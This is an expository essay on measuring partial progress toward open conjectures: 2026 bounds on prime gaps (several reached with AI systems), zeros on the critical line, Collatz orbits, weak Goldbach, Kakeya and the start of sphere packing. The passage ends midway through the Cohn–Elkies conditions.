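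A longer argument explains why no sieve of this kind should give a gap of 2 or 4. Every prime after 3 is one less or one more than a multiple of 6, so the candidates are 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and so on, with steps that alternate between 2 and 4. Suppose we keep only the stretches of the number line where the parity alternates from each candidate to the next. Number theorists expect the parities of nearby numbers to behave like independent coin tosses. If they do, the multiples of d are spread through these stretches just as they are everywhere else, and a sieve could not distinguish these stretches from the rest. Yet they contain no primes 2 or 4 apart, because neighbouring candidates never have the same parity. Candidates two places apart differ by 6 and have the same parity, so both can be prime. Anything the sieve proves must also hold in these stretches, where the smallest possible gap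 is 6.

This argument is strong, but it covers only one class of methods. It leaves open whether another kind of information could prove the twin prime conjecture, and such information exists for at least one other problem. In 1998 John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec proved that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴, such as 17 = 1² + 2⁴ and 97 = 9² + 2⁴. Only about x^(3/4) numbers up to x have this form, and such scarcity normally makes primes harder to find.

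Friedlander and Iwaniec added estimates for sums over the numbers of the form a² + b⁴ that factor as m × n, with separate coefficients for m and n. Each coefficient can be set to +1 if its number has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd. The product of the two coefficients then gives the parity of the count for m × n. If nearly all the numbers in the set had the same parity, nearly all the terms would have the same sign and the sum would be large. Friedlander and Iwaniec used the factorization a² + b⁴ = (a + b²i)(a − b²i) in the complex numbers to show that these sums are small. The set therefore cannot be one-sided like the one in Selberg's example. None of the proofs of the bounds on H1 contains a comparable estimate for n and n + 2.

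Weijie Su gave a similar account to Han (韩). In his view, a bound of 6 is already close to the limit of what sieves can do, and the parity barrier beyond it is structural, so finer numerical optimisation will not remove it.

### The records of August and September 2026

The best bound proved without any unproved conjecture, 246, was still far above these limits, though. In *A new bound for small gaps between primes*, Charton, Hong and colleagues give a structural reason why nobody improved the bound for over a decade. Polymath arranged its sieve so that the paired divisors stayed within the range of the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. A larger region for F would have improved the ratio, but it would also have produced divisors above the square root of N, for which no general estimate exists.

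Stadlmann changed the shape of the region. Her sieve admits every combination d₁, …, dₖ with a product up to about N^(1/4), as before, and adds a thin band of combinations with a slightly larger product. In the band, the dᵢ above a certain threshold can contribute only a limited amount to the product. The rest of the product has only small prime factors, which can be grouped into divisors of the sizes that Zhang's kind of estimate requires.

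Stadlmann could not use the existing estimates directly, because pairing a combination from the band with an ordinary one can produce a divisor with a prime factor as large as N^(1/4), which neither Polymath's estimates nor her own from 2023 allowed. She proved versions with weaker conditions. Then she had to integrate polynomials in 49 variables exactly over an awkward region. Even with 10 variables, direct integration in Mathematica could take ten minutes or more, and the time appeared to grow exponentially. She found recursions that replace the integration with matrix multiplication, although the full calculation could still take days.

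Her paper of 31 August gave H1 ≤ 240 with 49 shifts. She used polynomials of degree up to 21, whereas Polymath had needed degree 27 to reach 246. She presented the result as a proof of concept and said that a larger computation could improve it.

Others published improvements over the next few days. Terence Tao, as quoted by theHigherGeometer, called the rush an "unedifying spectacle". On 1 September Shiva Kintali published a bound of 236. According to MathWorld, he directed work by Claude, ChatGPT and two open-weight models, had OpenAI's Codex write the code, and checked the result himself. Hanxin Zhang published a second proof of 240 on 2 September, attributing it to GPT-5.6 Sol. *Bounded Gaps Between Primes: An Upper Bound of 236* (Song and Yue, 2026), submitted on 4 September, gives another proof of 236.

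Charton and colleagues, who work with the company Axiom Math, reached 212 on 3 September by optimising Stadlmann's method. They credit her with the analytic ideas and sharpened the argument in three places:

- They stated each estimate in terms of the divisors that its proof actually uses, where a simpler condition would have excluded some usable cases.
- They checked the conditions over the whole range of possible factorisations instead of at a single worst case.
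- They treated divisors very close to the square root of N separately, so that no part of the range was left uncovered.

An extensive parameter search on a computing cluster then gave a ratio of 4.00438 with 45 shifts.

Later the same day Anthropic announced a bound of 188, according to Su, and OpenAI made its bound of 186 public. Su's work had begun before any of these papers appeared. He told Han that on 15 August he used an internal version of GPT-6 Astra to improve 246 to 240. The model reached 188 fairly soon afterwards and 186 after further exploration. OpenAI's paper is dated 30 August, one day before Stadlmann's.

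The table lists the bounds by the date of the paper or, for Anthropic, the announcement. The number of shifts is the size of the narrowest admissible tuple with that width.

| Date in 2026 | Bound on H1 | Shifts | Who or what produced the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August | 186 | 40 | GPT-6 Astra, for OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* |
| 31 August | 240 | 49 | Stadlmann, without AI |
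| 1 September | 236 | 48 | Kintali, with several AI systems |
| 2 September | 240 | 49 | GPT-5.6 Sol, for Hanxin Zhang |
| 3 September | 212 | 45 | Charton and colleagues, from Stadlmann's method |
| 3 September | 188 | 41 | an Anthropic model |
| 4 September | 182 | 39 | GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Sharifi |

### How OpenAI reached 40 shifts

OpenAI's argument starts from the same pairing of divisors. Let D be the product d₁d₂…dₖ for one combination and E the product for the combination paired with it. The proof needs an estimate of how evenly primes spread among the remainders on division by Q, the least common multiple of D and E. When Q exceeds the square root of N, the available estimates apply only if Q can be split into factors of prescribed sizes.

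Having only small prime factors is enough for this, but the estimates need less. A number is Y-densely divisible if, for every target size R up to the number itself, it has a divisor between R/Y and R. Triple dense divisibility is a stronger version in which the factors can be chosen so that they split further in the same way. For a number Q without repeated prime factors, it is sufficient that, for every prime p above Y that divides Q, p³ is at most Y times the product of all the smaller primes dividing Q.

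Applying the test to Q helps because small primes in E can make up for a large prime in D. For example, let Y = 13 and D = 146 = 2 × 73. The divisors of D are 1, 2, 73 and 146, and the jump from 2 to 73 is too large, so D is not densely divisible. Now let E = 15,015 = 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13, so that Q = DE = 2,192,190. The primes in Q below 73 multiply to 30,030. Q passes the test because 73³ = 389,017 is less than 13 × 30,030 = 390,390.

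The sieve must select D and E before pairing them, so OpenAI needed separate conditions on D and E that together guarantee the test for Q. It wrote p³ as f(p) × g(p). The condition on D limits f(p) times the product of the primes in D that are at least p, and the condition on E limits g(p) times the corresponding product for E. Multiplying the two inequalities gives the required bound on p³. A smaller f(p) allows more large primes in D, but it makes g(p) larger, which allows fewer in E. The split can vary with p, and GPT-6 Astra used that freedom in the numerical optimisation. Su says that the conditions on D and E were the key step and that the model supplied them.

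This enlarges the region on which F can be nonzero. In Polymath's sieve, D could reach N^0.26 only when E was at most N^0.24, which kept Q below N^0.5. OpenAI lets D reach about N^0.274 while E stays near N^0.25, so Q can reach about N^0.524, just inside the range of the estimates from Polymath8a and Stadlmann's 2023 paper. OpenAI also recovers part of a non-negative term that Polymath had dropped, using a function that Stadlmann constructed. This function never exceeds the indicator of the primes, has a total at most 0.002% smaller, and is known to be evenly spread over a slightly larger range.

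In 2014, Polymath had already proposed using dense divisibility to enlarge the region. OpenAI's paper notes that the difficulty then was evaluating the integrals when k is around 50.

Su found the final step, from 188 to 186, the most laborious. It corresponds to going from 41 shifts to 40. He considers the result a substantial technical advance within the existing framework, but not a major mathematical breakthrough. He says the fundamental obstacle to the twin prime conjecture is unchanged. He warns against assuming that the same route will lead below 100, and thinks an unconditional single-digit bound would need an essential improvement in the sieve.

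The inequality behind the limits on Mₖ gives some support for this caution. With D up to N^0.274, the variables can add up to about 1.097, compared with 1.04 for Polymath on the same scale. The upper limit is then about 4.15 for 40 shifts. For 34 shifts it is 3.99, so a region of this size cannot work with fewer than 35 shifts, whatever function is used, and the narrowest tuple with 35 shifts has width 158. Getting below 158 would take a larger region, and therefore estimates for still larger divisors or for more kinds of them.

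### 182, and intervals with more primes

Su also predicted that 186 would be improved, and a paper dated 4 September already gave 182. Its proof uses 39 shifts and two new estimates for the distribution of primes, which GPT-6 Astra and Sharifi present in companion papers. The function F, described by 726 rational coefficients, depends on both the sizes of the divisors and their individual prime factors.

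The region that the estimates allow is too complicated to integrate over directly, so the proof starts with a larger and simpler region, where the weighted prime count exceeds the total weight by a normalised surplus of about 0.000277. Removing the parts that the estimates do not cover reduces the surplus by at most 0.000212. This leaves at least about 0.000065, and any positive surplus is enough. A Lean proof shows that the prime gap bound follows from the numerical results and the estimates for sums over finite fields.

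In October, Lewulis turned to intervals that contain three or more primes. For three primes, Stadlmann's 2023 paper had given a bound of 396,504. Mark Patrick Roeling improved on it in a preprint of September 2026. Lewulis, working independently and with different methods, obtained a slightly better bound of 31,140, which needs only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. He multiplied a product of the factors 1/(1 + atᵢ) by a polynomial in the sum of the variables. For functions of this form, a Laplace transform reduces an integral in thousands of variables to one in a single variable. A preprint by Annanay Kapila, which Lewulis cites, adds OpenAI's methods and gives a bound of 20,370.

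The fall is so steep because earlier calculations for three primes were far from the method's limit. Maynard's criterion requires a ratio above 8 for three primes, and the inequality shows that fewer than 2,973 shifts cannot reach it. Polymath had needed 35,410 shifts, even with estimates of Zhang's type, and Lewulis needed 3,438. For two primes, by contrast, Polymath's functions were already within 1.5% of the largest possible ratio at 50 shifts, and the records of 2026 depended on enlarging the region.

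## What fraction of the gap has been closed?

A gap-closed score divides the improvement achieved by the distance from a baseline to a target. Zhang's bound on H1 was 70 million, the best bound in September 2026 was 182, and the twin prime conjecture requires 2. With 70 million as the baseline and 2 as the target, Polymath's bound of 246 closes 69,999,754/69,999,998 of the gap, or about 99.9997%. The bounds of 186 and 182 round to the same percentage. But Su told 韩 that a solution of the conjecture is still very far away.

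### The same bounds on three scales

On a logarithmic scale, every halving of the bound counts as the same amount of progress. Going from 70 million to 2 takes about 25.1 halvings. Reaching 246 takes 18.1 halvings, or 72% of the total, and reaching 186 takes 18.5, or 74%.

A reciprocal scale, using 1/B instead of B, also has a reasonable interpretation. A bound of B leaves B/2 candidate gaps, and at least one of them occurs infinitely often, so a candidate picked at random has at least a 2/B chance of doing so. This minimum is 0.81% for a bound of 246 and 1.08% for 186, and it reaches 100% when B is 2.

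The baseline in the table is 70 million for the first two scales and "no finite bound" for the reciprocal scale.

| Bound on H1 | Linear | Logarithmic | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.000003% |
| 4,680 | 99.9933% | 55% | 0.04% |
| 600 | 99.9991% | 67% | 0.33% |
| 246 | 99.9997% | 72% | 0.81% |
| 186 | 99.9997% | 74% | 1.08% |
| 182 | 99.9997% | 74% | 1.10% |

The fraction of the distance closed by Zhang's step, from no finite bound to 70 million, is undefined on a linear or logarithmic scale, because the distance from infinity to 2 is infinite on both. On the reciprocal scale, where 1/B is 0 when B is infinite, the step closes three millionths of one percent of the distance. So the step that Su considers the most influential in this line of work has either no score or the lowest score in the table.

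The general formula is

score = (s(baseline) − s(bound)) / (s(baseline) − s(endpoint)),

where s can be any increasing function. The three columns use s(B) = B, log B and −1/B. Every choice of s ranks the bounds in the same order, but the percentages can be almost anything. To place 246 at 10%, for example, one can assign 0% to 70 million, 10% to 246 and 100% to 2, and join these points with straight lines.

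The relative sizes of the steps also depend on the scale. The step from 70 million to 4,680 is more than a million times as large as the step from 246 to 186 on the linear scale, but only about a sixth as large on the reciprocal scale. A percentage adds information to the ranking only if there is a reason to prefer its scale, such as evidence that equal distances on it take equal amounts of work. That isn't true of any of these three scales, since Su's shortest step, from 188 to 186, took him the most work.

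### Other baselines and endpoints

The twin prime conjecture gives an endpoint, a gap of 2, but no baseline. If Maynard had found his argument before Zhang found his, the natural baseline would have been 600, and a bound of 186 would close 69% of the distance to 2 on a linear scale or 21% on a logarithmic one.

The fraction also depends on the choice of endpoint. The parity barrier keeps sieves from proving a bound below 6, so one might measure the progress of 2026 from 246 toward 6. The move to 186 then closes 60 of 240 units, or 25% (7.5% on a logarithmic scale). The same move closes 68% if the endpoint is instead 158, the smallest bound that the inequality for Mₖ leaves open for a region as large as OpenAI's.

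These last figures measure only how much further a method could improve the bound. The 68% would help someone decide whether to keep optimising the sieve over that region. It has no bearing on how close the twin prime conjecture is to a proof, because a bound of 158 would leave the conjecture open.

### The proportion of zeros on the critical line

Some partial results are fractions to begin with, so nobody has to choose a scale for them. The best-known example concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a complex number s with real part above 1, it is the sum

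ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and there is a standard way to extend it to all other complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, the nontrivial zeros, whose real parts all lie between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2, which places it on a vertical line called the critical line.

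Let N(T) be the number of nontrivial zeros with imaginary part between 0 and T, and N₀(T) the number of those on the critical line. The proportion of zeros on the line is the lower limit of N₀(T)/N(T) as T grows. Number theorists worked for decades on lower bounds for this proportion while the hypothesis was unproved.

| Year | Result | Proportion on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Hardy | infinitely many zeros, but no positive proportion |
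| 1942 | Selberg | some positive proportion |
| 1974 | Levinson | more than 1/3 |
| 1989 | Conrey | more than 2/5 (0.4088) |
| 2018 | Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler | more than 5/12 (0.4173) |
| August 2026 | Alpöge and Furman, with Claude | more than 2/3 (0.6725) |

Levinson's method, which Conrey and later authors refined, multiplies the zeta function by a mollifier, a finite sum that dampens its large values. The smaller the average square of such a product, the larger the proportion of zeros the method proves to lie on the line. Pratt, Robles and colleagues (2018) point out in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ* that this is a gamble, because wasteful estimates can give a useless negative bound. Longer mollifiers generally give better bounds. Levinson's had about T^(1/2) terms and Conrey's about T^(4/7).

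The bound of 2/3 came from a different method. Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, present an argument that Claude found and they checked. It builds on one that Montgomery made in 1973, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Montgomery showed that a certain sum over pairs of zeros is about 4N/3, where N is the number of zeros counted with multiplicity. Each distinct zero of multiplicity m contributes m² to this sum, and pairs of different zeros never contribute a negative amount, so the m² terms add up to at most about 4N/3. The sum of 2m − m² over the distinct zeros is therefore at least about 2N − 4N/3, or 2N/3. Since 2m − m² is 1 for a simple zero and at most 0 for a multiple zero, there are at least about 2N/3 simple zeros.

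Without the Riemann hypothesis, pairs that involve zeros off the line can contribute negative amounts. Claude's argument replaces the term-by-term comparison with a matrix inequality in which two mirror-image zeros off the line count as much as a double zero on it. It follows that at least 2/3 of the zeros are simple and on the line. Montgomery and Taylor's better choice of weights raises this to 0.6725.

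The proportion rose by less than one percentage point between 1989 and 2018, which gave little indication that such a jump was possible. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, gives another proof of the 0.6725 bound, drawing on two papers from about 2000, one by Bombieri and one by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined their methods to reach 2/3 about 26 years earlier.

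### Why 100% would not have been enough

The proportion of zeros on the critical line is a limit, so a sparse enough set of exceptions doesn't change it. Suppose about √T of the zeros up to height T lay off the line. Up to height 10²⁴, there would be a trillion exceptions among roughly 8 × 10²⁴ zeros, or about one in eight trillion. That share would shrink toward zero as T grew, so the proportion on the line would be 100%. But the Riemann hypothesis would still be false, with infinitely many counterexamples.

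Computations had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis up to height 3 × 10¹², according to *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Knausgård, 2026). All of the roughly 12 trillion zeros in that range are on the critical line, but they add nothing to the proved proportion, because no finite set of zeros affects the limit.

The proportion also measures something different from the exponent θ in the estimate for the number of primes. A single zero with real part 0.8 would prevent θ from going below 0.8, even if the proportion were 100%. A proof of 100% would therefore not by itself improve the error term for primes.

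In the terminology for H1, the proportion has a maximum but no endpoint. The length of the mollifier in Levinson's method does have an endpoint. Pratt and colleagues cite a theorem of Bettin and Gonek that the Riemann hypothesis would follow if the method worked with mollifiers of unlimited length.

Alpöge and Furman point out that the newer method's inputs also hold for certain relatives of the zeta function for which the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is false. The totals in the argument would also be the same if 2/3 of the zeros were simple and on the line and all the others formed double zeros. They put the upper limit for arguments that use this kind of information at about 0.682.

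Later improvements were small. In September, Wang (2026), in *Proportions of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, raised the 0.6725 by about 0.00000007, and in October Knausgård reached 0.67354. Although the measure is already a fraction, one can still ask what part of the remaining distance Knausgård's gain over 0.6725 covers, and the answer again depends on the endpoint:

- 0.3% of the distance to 100%;
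- 11% of the distance to 0.68185, his limit for a broad class of weights;
- 78% of the distance to 0.67383, his limit for the weights he actually used;
- 97% of the distance to 0.67357, his limit for those weights when the argument compares only eight consecutive zeros at a time.

The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that every nontrivial zero lies on the critical line, so these bounds on the zeros' location are now obsolete. The conjecture that all the zeros are simple is separate and is not known to follow from the hypothesis. Knausgård had proved that at least 67.8% are simple. An older theorem gives at least 19/27, or 70.4%, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, so the November proof made that bound unconditional.

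### Almost all Collatz orbits

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule for whole numbers. If a number is even, halve it. If it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 7, the rule gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1, and it appears to still be open as of early December 2026.

One series of partial results concerns how low a typical Collatz orbit, the sequence starting from a number N, must go. Terras and Everett independently proved that almost every orbit falls below N. Allouche lowered this to N^θ for any exponent θ above about 0.869, and Korec for any exponent above about 0.792. In *Almost all orbits of the Collatz map attain almost bounded values*, Tao (2019) proved that almost every orbit falls below f(N), for any function f that grows without limit. This includes extremely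 slow-growing functions such as log log log N, which does not reach 10 until N has more than 10^9,565 digits.

Every positive exponent now works, so no further progress can come from lowering the exponent. Yet the theorem does not imply that almost every N reaches 1, let alone the full conjecture. Suppose half of all starting numbers ended up in a second cycle whose smallest member m was enormous. Their orbits would still fall below f(N) once N was large enough for f(N) to exceed m. A second cycle is a realistic worry, because the similar rule with 3N − 1 in place of 3N + 1 has a cycle through 1 and 2 and another that runs 5, 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5.

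"Almost all" also has a weaker meaning here than in the results on Goldbach's conjecture. Tao uses logarithmic density, which gives each number N a weight of 1/N. The blocks of numbers from M to 2M, for M = 2², 2⁴, 2⁸, 2¹⁶ and so on, doubling the exponent each time, together have logarithmic density zero, so a theorem of this kind could fail on all of them. But at the end of each block, the blocks so far contain at least half of all the numbers up to that point.

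A natural next step would be to replace f(N) with a fixed constant C. Tao expects this to be almost as hard as the full conjecture. If even one orbit stayed above C forever, heuristic arguments suggest that a positive share of all starting numbers would reach that orbit before falling below C, and so would also stay above C. By contrast, a single zero off the critical line would not change the proportion of zeros that lie on it.

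Krasikov and Lagarias proved that, among the numbers up to x, at least a constant multiple of x^0.84 reach 1 under the Collatz map. On a logarithmic scale, this is 84% of the way to all of them. As a proportion of the numbers up to x, however, this lower bound shrinks to zero as x grows.

Tao's theorem might eventually lead to a proof that the conjecture holds for a positive proportion of starting numbers. The theorem is equivalent to the statement that for any percentage below 100, there is a constant C such that at least that percentage of orbits fall below C. Computers have checked that every starting number up to 2⁶⁸, or about 2.95 × 10²⁰, reaches 1. A proof that C is below 2⁶⁸ for 1% of orbits would therefore show that the conjecture holds for at least 1% of starting numbers, measured by logarithmic density. Tao credits Ben Green with this observation, and says that a sufficiently explicit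 version of the theorem's proof could in principle give such a bound.

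## When did better numbers lead to a full proof?

Green's observation about the Collatz conjecture combines a theorem with an explicit constant and a computer check of small cases. Mathematicians have used this combination to prove at least one famous conjecture, the weak Goldbach conjecture that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes (for example, 21 = 3 + 7 + 11). In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved it for every odd number above some constant C, which left finitely many cases.

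### The weak Goldbach conjecture

The proof would be complete once C was below the number up to which computers had checked the conjecture. Anyone could look up this endpoint, which rose as computers improved. According to *The ternary Goldbach problem* (2015), Vinogradov's first proof gave no hope of finding out how large C was. *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (Helfgott, 2013) lists the values that later authors obtained and lowers C to 10²⁷.

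| Year | Authors | Threshold C | Digits in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Borozdkin | 3^(3^15) | about 6.8 million |
| 1989 | Chen and Wang | 3.33 × 10^43,000 | 43,001 |
| 2002 | Liu and Wang | 2 × 10^1,346 | 1,347 |
| 2013 | Helfgott | 10^27 | 28 |

The method behind these values, the circle method, counts the ways to write n as a sum of three primes. Let e(t) stand for e^(2πit), a point that goes once round a circle as t goes from 0 to 1, and let S(α) be the sum of (log p) × e(pα) over the primes p up to n. Expanding S(α)³ gives a term e((p₁ + p₂ + p₃)α) for every triple of primes. Multiplying by e(−nα) and integrating over α from 0 to 1 removes every triple whose sum is not n, because its term goes round the circle a whole number of times and averages to zero. This leaves a weighted count of the triples with sum n, and the conjecture holds for n if the count is positive.

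When α is close to a fraction with a small denominator, such as 1/3, S(α) is large, and the even spread of primes among remainders determines its value quite precisely. These ranges of α, the major arcs, give a main term proportional to n². On the remaining ranges, the minor arcs, an upper bound is enough. The usual one is the largest value of |S| there times the integral of |S|². That integral is about n log n, so |S| must stay below a small multiple of n/log n. The known estimates guarantee this only for large n, which is why the method leaves a threshold. (With two primes instead of three, there is no spare factor of S to bound, so this argument does not reach the strong Goldbach conjecture.)

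Helfgott improved both factors. He proved stronger bounds for |S|. He also grouped the minor arcs by denominator, which replaced most of the factor log n, about 62 at 10²⁷, with the logarithm of a much smaller number. This let him use a fixed limit on the denominators of the major arcs, whereas the limit in earlier work grew with n. The major arcs then involved only finitely many L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and govern how primes are distributed among remainders. David Platt had already checked enough of their zeros by computer.

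The remaining cases were easy by comparison. Other researchers had confirmed that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸ is a sum of two primes. Helfgott and Platt (2013), in *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30*, used this result to write odd numbers as sums of three primes. They built a "ladder" of primes with gaps smaller than 4 × 10¹⁸, so that subtracting a suitable prime on the ladder from an odd number leaves an even number in the checked range. For example, checking the even numbers up to 100 is enough to handle 1,001, because subtracting the prime 919 leaves 82, which is 3 + 79. Building a ladder to 10²⁷ takes about 25 hours on one processor core, and Helfgott and Platt's ladder goes almost 9,000 times as high.

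Each reduction brought C closer to a size at which computers could check every remaining case, but none before 2013 reached it. By 2002 the number of digits in C had fallen 99.98% of the way from Borozdkin's value to Helfgott's. Even so, computing power would have had to double more than 4,000 more times to extend a check from 10²⁷ to 10^1,346. Helfgott remarks that no conceivable computation in our physical universe could have handled a threshold that large, so the mathematics had to improve drastically.

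A conditional theorem showed more clearly what was missing. In 1997 Deshouillers, Effinger, te Riele and Zinoviev proved the conjecture for every odd number above 5, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. They too used an analytic argument above a moderate constant and a computer check below it. So the circle method was already strong enough, given more knowledge of the zeros of L-functions. The November 2026 proof covers this hypothesis, as Rubinstein (2026) confirmed by machine in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, so the 1997 argument is now a second unconditional proof.

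Another series of numbers seemed much closer to its endpoint. In 1930 Schnirelman proved that there is some k for which every whole number above 1 is a sum of at most k primes. The two Goldbach conjectures together are equivalent to k = 3. Klimov showed in 1969 that k is at most 6 billion, and by 1983 Riesel and Vaughan had lowered this bound to 19. Ramaré proved in 1995 that six primes are enough for every even number, and Tao later proved that five are enough for every odd number above 1. Five is only two more than three, while C was still astronomically large, but Helfgott proved the conjecture about odd numbers by lowering C. He also built on Ramaré's ideas about sieves, so the two lines of work were not entirely separate.

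### The Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions

The best bound for the Kakeya conjecture hardly improved in the 25 years before the proof. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. In 1928 Abram Besicovitch discovered that such sets in the plane can have arbitrarily small area, and some even have area zero (Tao 2026, *Rotating needles in space*). The conjecture is that a Kakeya set nevertheless has full dimension, which is 3 in space.

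Replacing each segment with a tube of small radius δ turns this into a question about volume. About 1/δ² tubes point in distinguishable directions, and each has a volume of about δ², so without overlaps they would fill a volume of about 1. If overlaps reduce the volume to about δ^a, the set has dimension 3 − a. The conjecture is that a is always 0, meaning the volume shrinks more slowly than any fixed positive power of δ.

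| Year | Authors | Largest possible a | Smallest possible dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 1991 | simple counting | 1 | 2 |
| 1991 | Bourgain | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| 1995 | Wolff | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| 2000 | Katz, Łaba and Tao | 1/2 − 10⁻¹⁰ | 5/2 + 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2025 | Wang and Zahl | 0 | 3 |

Wolff's bound uses the fact that if two lines meet at a point, any third line that meets both of them elsewhere lies in the same plane. Only a few of the lines in a Kakeya set can lie in one plane. For tubes with a radius of one millionth, the improvement by Nets Katz, Izabella Łaba and Terence Tao raises the guaranteed volume by only about 1.4 parts in a billion, ignoring constant factors. It also applies to only one of the standard definitions of dimension. But while proving it, they found out why 5/2 was so hard to pass.

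The reason is the Heisenberg group example, a set in complex space that closely resembles a Kakeya set. It consists of all triples of complex numbers (x, y, z) for which z has the same imaginary part as x times the complex conjugate of y. This set contains many complex lines. For any real numbers a, b, c and d, it contains the point (s, c + di + bs, a + (c − di)s) for every complex number s. This is because the first coordinate times the conjugate of the second is (c − di)s + b|s|², which differs from the third coordinate by a real number.

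These lines cluster in planes no more than the lines of a Kakeya set would, yet the set is smaller than the whole space. Complex space with three coordinates has six real dimensions, and one real equation reduces them to five, or 5/2 complex dimensions. Wolff's argument uses only facts that also hold for this example, so no argument from those facts alone can prove a dimension greater than 5/2. In *A Survey of the Kakeya conjecture, 2000-2025*, Zahl (2025) calls such an example a near miss and treats it as a barrier to certain techniques.

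A proof therefore had to use a property that real Kakeya sets have and the example lacks. One difference is that the lines in the example do not point in every direction, since b has to be real. Another is that the complex numbers contain a set of half their dimension that is closed under addition and multiplication, namely the real numbers, while the real numbers contain no similar set.

Katz, Łaba and Tao used the difference in directions. They supposed that a Kakeya set of dimension 5/2 exists and showed that its tubes would have to share three properties with the example:

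- Stickiness: tubes with similar directions lie close together, so they pack into fatter tubes about as tightly as they can.
- Planiness: the tubes through a typical point lie nearly in one plane.
- Graininess: the tubes together fill out small flat plates, or grains, with thickness δ and sides of length √δ.

They then cut the set with three parallel planes at heights 0, 1/2 and 1. A tube that passes through a at the bottom and b at the top passes through (a + b)/2 in the middle, and b − a gives its direction. By a theorem about sums and differences, if there are few midpoints, there are also few directions. This contradicts the requirement that a Kakeya set include all directions. Without the structural description, the same argument gives a dimension only slightly above 2.

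Katz and Tao turned the description into a plan for proving the full conjecture. They wanted to show that every counterexample, whatever its dimension, has the three properties. They would then extract from it a fractal set of real numbers that is nearly closed under addition and multiplication, which a theorem of Bourgain rules out. Bennett, Carbery and Tao proved a theorem that implies planiness, and Larry Guth proved graininess. Nobody knew how to prove that every counterexample must be sticky. Katz and Tao gave up in 2014, and Tao published the plan on his blog.

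There was even some evidence against the plan. Katz and Zahl found a second near miss of dimension 5/2, over a different number system, and this one is not sticky. By dealing with both, they proved that the dimension exceeds 5/2 by at least a small amount under the stricter definition too. In *Introduction to the proof of the Kakeya conjecture*, Guth (2025) recalls that only a couple of years earlier he was quite pessimistic about reducing the general problem to the sticky case. His first sign that this might work came from a related question about Furstenberg sets. In 2024 Orponen and Shmerkin solved the sticky case of that question, and Ren and Wang soon reduced the rest to the sticky case and one other case.

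Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the sticky case of the Kakeya conjecture in *Sticky Kakeya sets and the sticky Kakeya conjecture* (2022). Suppose that in the worst sticky arrangement of tubes of radius δ, about δ^(−σ) tubes pass through a typical point, for some σ above 0. These thin tubes can be grouped into fat tubes of radius ρ. The number of thin tubes through a point is at most the number of fat tubes through it times the number of thin tubes through it within one fat tube. The fat tubes and the rescaled contents of each one are also sticky, so these two numbers are at most about ρ^(−σ) and (δ/ρ)^(−σ). These bounds multiply to δ^(−σ), the number assumed at the start, so both numbers must be about as large as possible for every ρ, and the arrangement looks much the same at every scale.

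This self-similarity, together with planiness, produces the grains. Wang and Zahl encoded the grains' positions at two scales as two sets of points in the plane, F and G. They showed that G would have unusually small projections, or shadows, in most directions between points of F. Recent theorems about projections rule this out for real numbers unless F and G lie on perpendicular lines, a case that Wang and Zahl treated separately. In complex space, F and G can both consist of points with real coordinates, so the argument does not rule out the Heisenberg example. Hickman (2025), in *The Kakeya Conjecture*, notes that the finished proof uses projection theory where Katz and Tao had planned to use Bourgain's theorem.

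Wang and Zahl (2025), *Volume estimates for unions of convex sets, and the Kakeya set conjecture*, extended the proof from sticky sets to all sets. If an arrangement is not sticky, then at some scale each fat tube contains fewer thin tubes than it could. This means fewer crossings inside each fat tube but more fat tubes, and in earlier attempts the second effect cancelled the gain from the first. Wang and Zahl counted only the fat tubes whose thin tubes pass through the point. To bound this number, they used graininess again. Groups of grains become tubes when suitably stretched, so a bound already proved for tubes also controls the grains. Any bound with an exponent above 0 therefore leads to a better one, and repeating the step brings the exponent down to 0.

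The records turned out to be unnecessary for the full proof. The 2025 proof starts its repeated improvement from a version of Wolff's estimate, but *A streamlined proof of the Kakeya set conjecture in ℝ³* (Guth, Wang and Zahl, 2026) starts the same process from the trivial bound. Two teams have together verified the complete proof in Lean. The argument about sums and differences, which had produced the gain of 10⁻¹⁰, is also gone, because the final theorem no longer requires the tubes to point in different directions. Zahl says that the ideas behind his improvement with Katz played no substantial role either. The proof did keep the 2000 paper's account of what a counterexample would look like.

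### Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions

In sphere packing, by contrast, the number was a strong hint. The problem is to find the largest fraction of n-dimensional space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. Any packing gives a lower bound on this density, so a matching upper bound solves the problem. In 8 dimensions, the best known packing centred the balls on the points of the E₈ lattice and had a density of π⁴/384, about 25.4%. In 24 dimensions, the best known packing used the Leech lattice and had a density of about 0.19%.

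Linear programming bounds had been in use for error-correcting codes since 1972, as *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (2019) recounts. Cohn and Elkies, in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*, published in 2003, developed a version that applies directly to spheres. One looks for a well-behaved function f on n-dimensional space with two properties:

- f(x) is at most 0 whenever x is at distance r or more from the origin.
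- Its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves, is never negative, and f̂(0) is positive.

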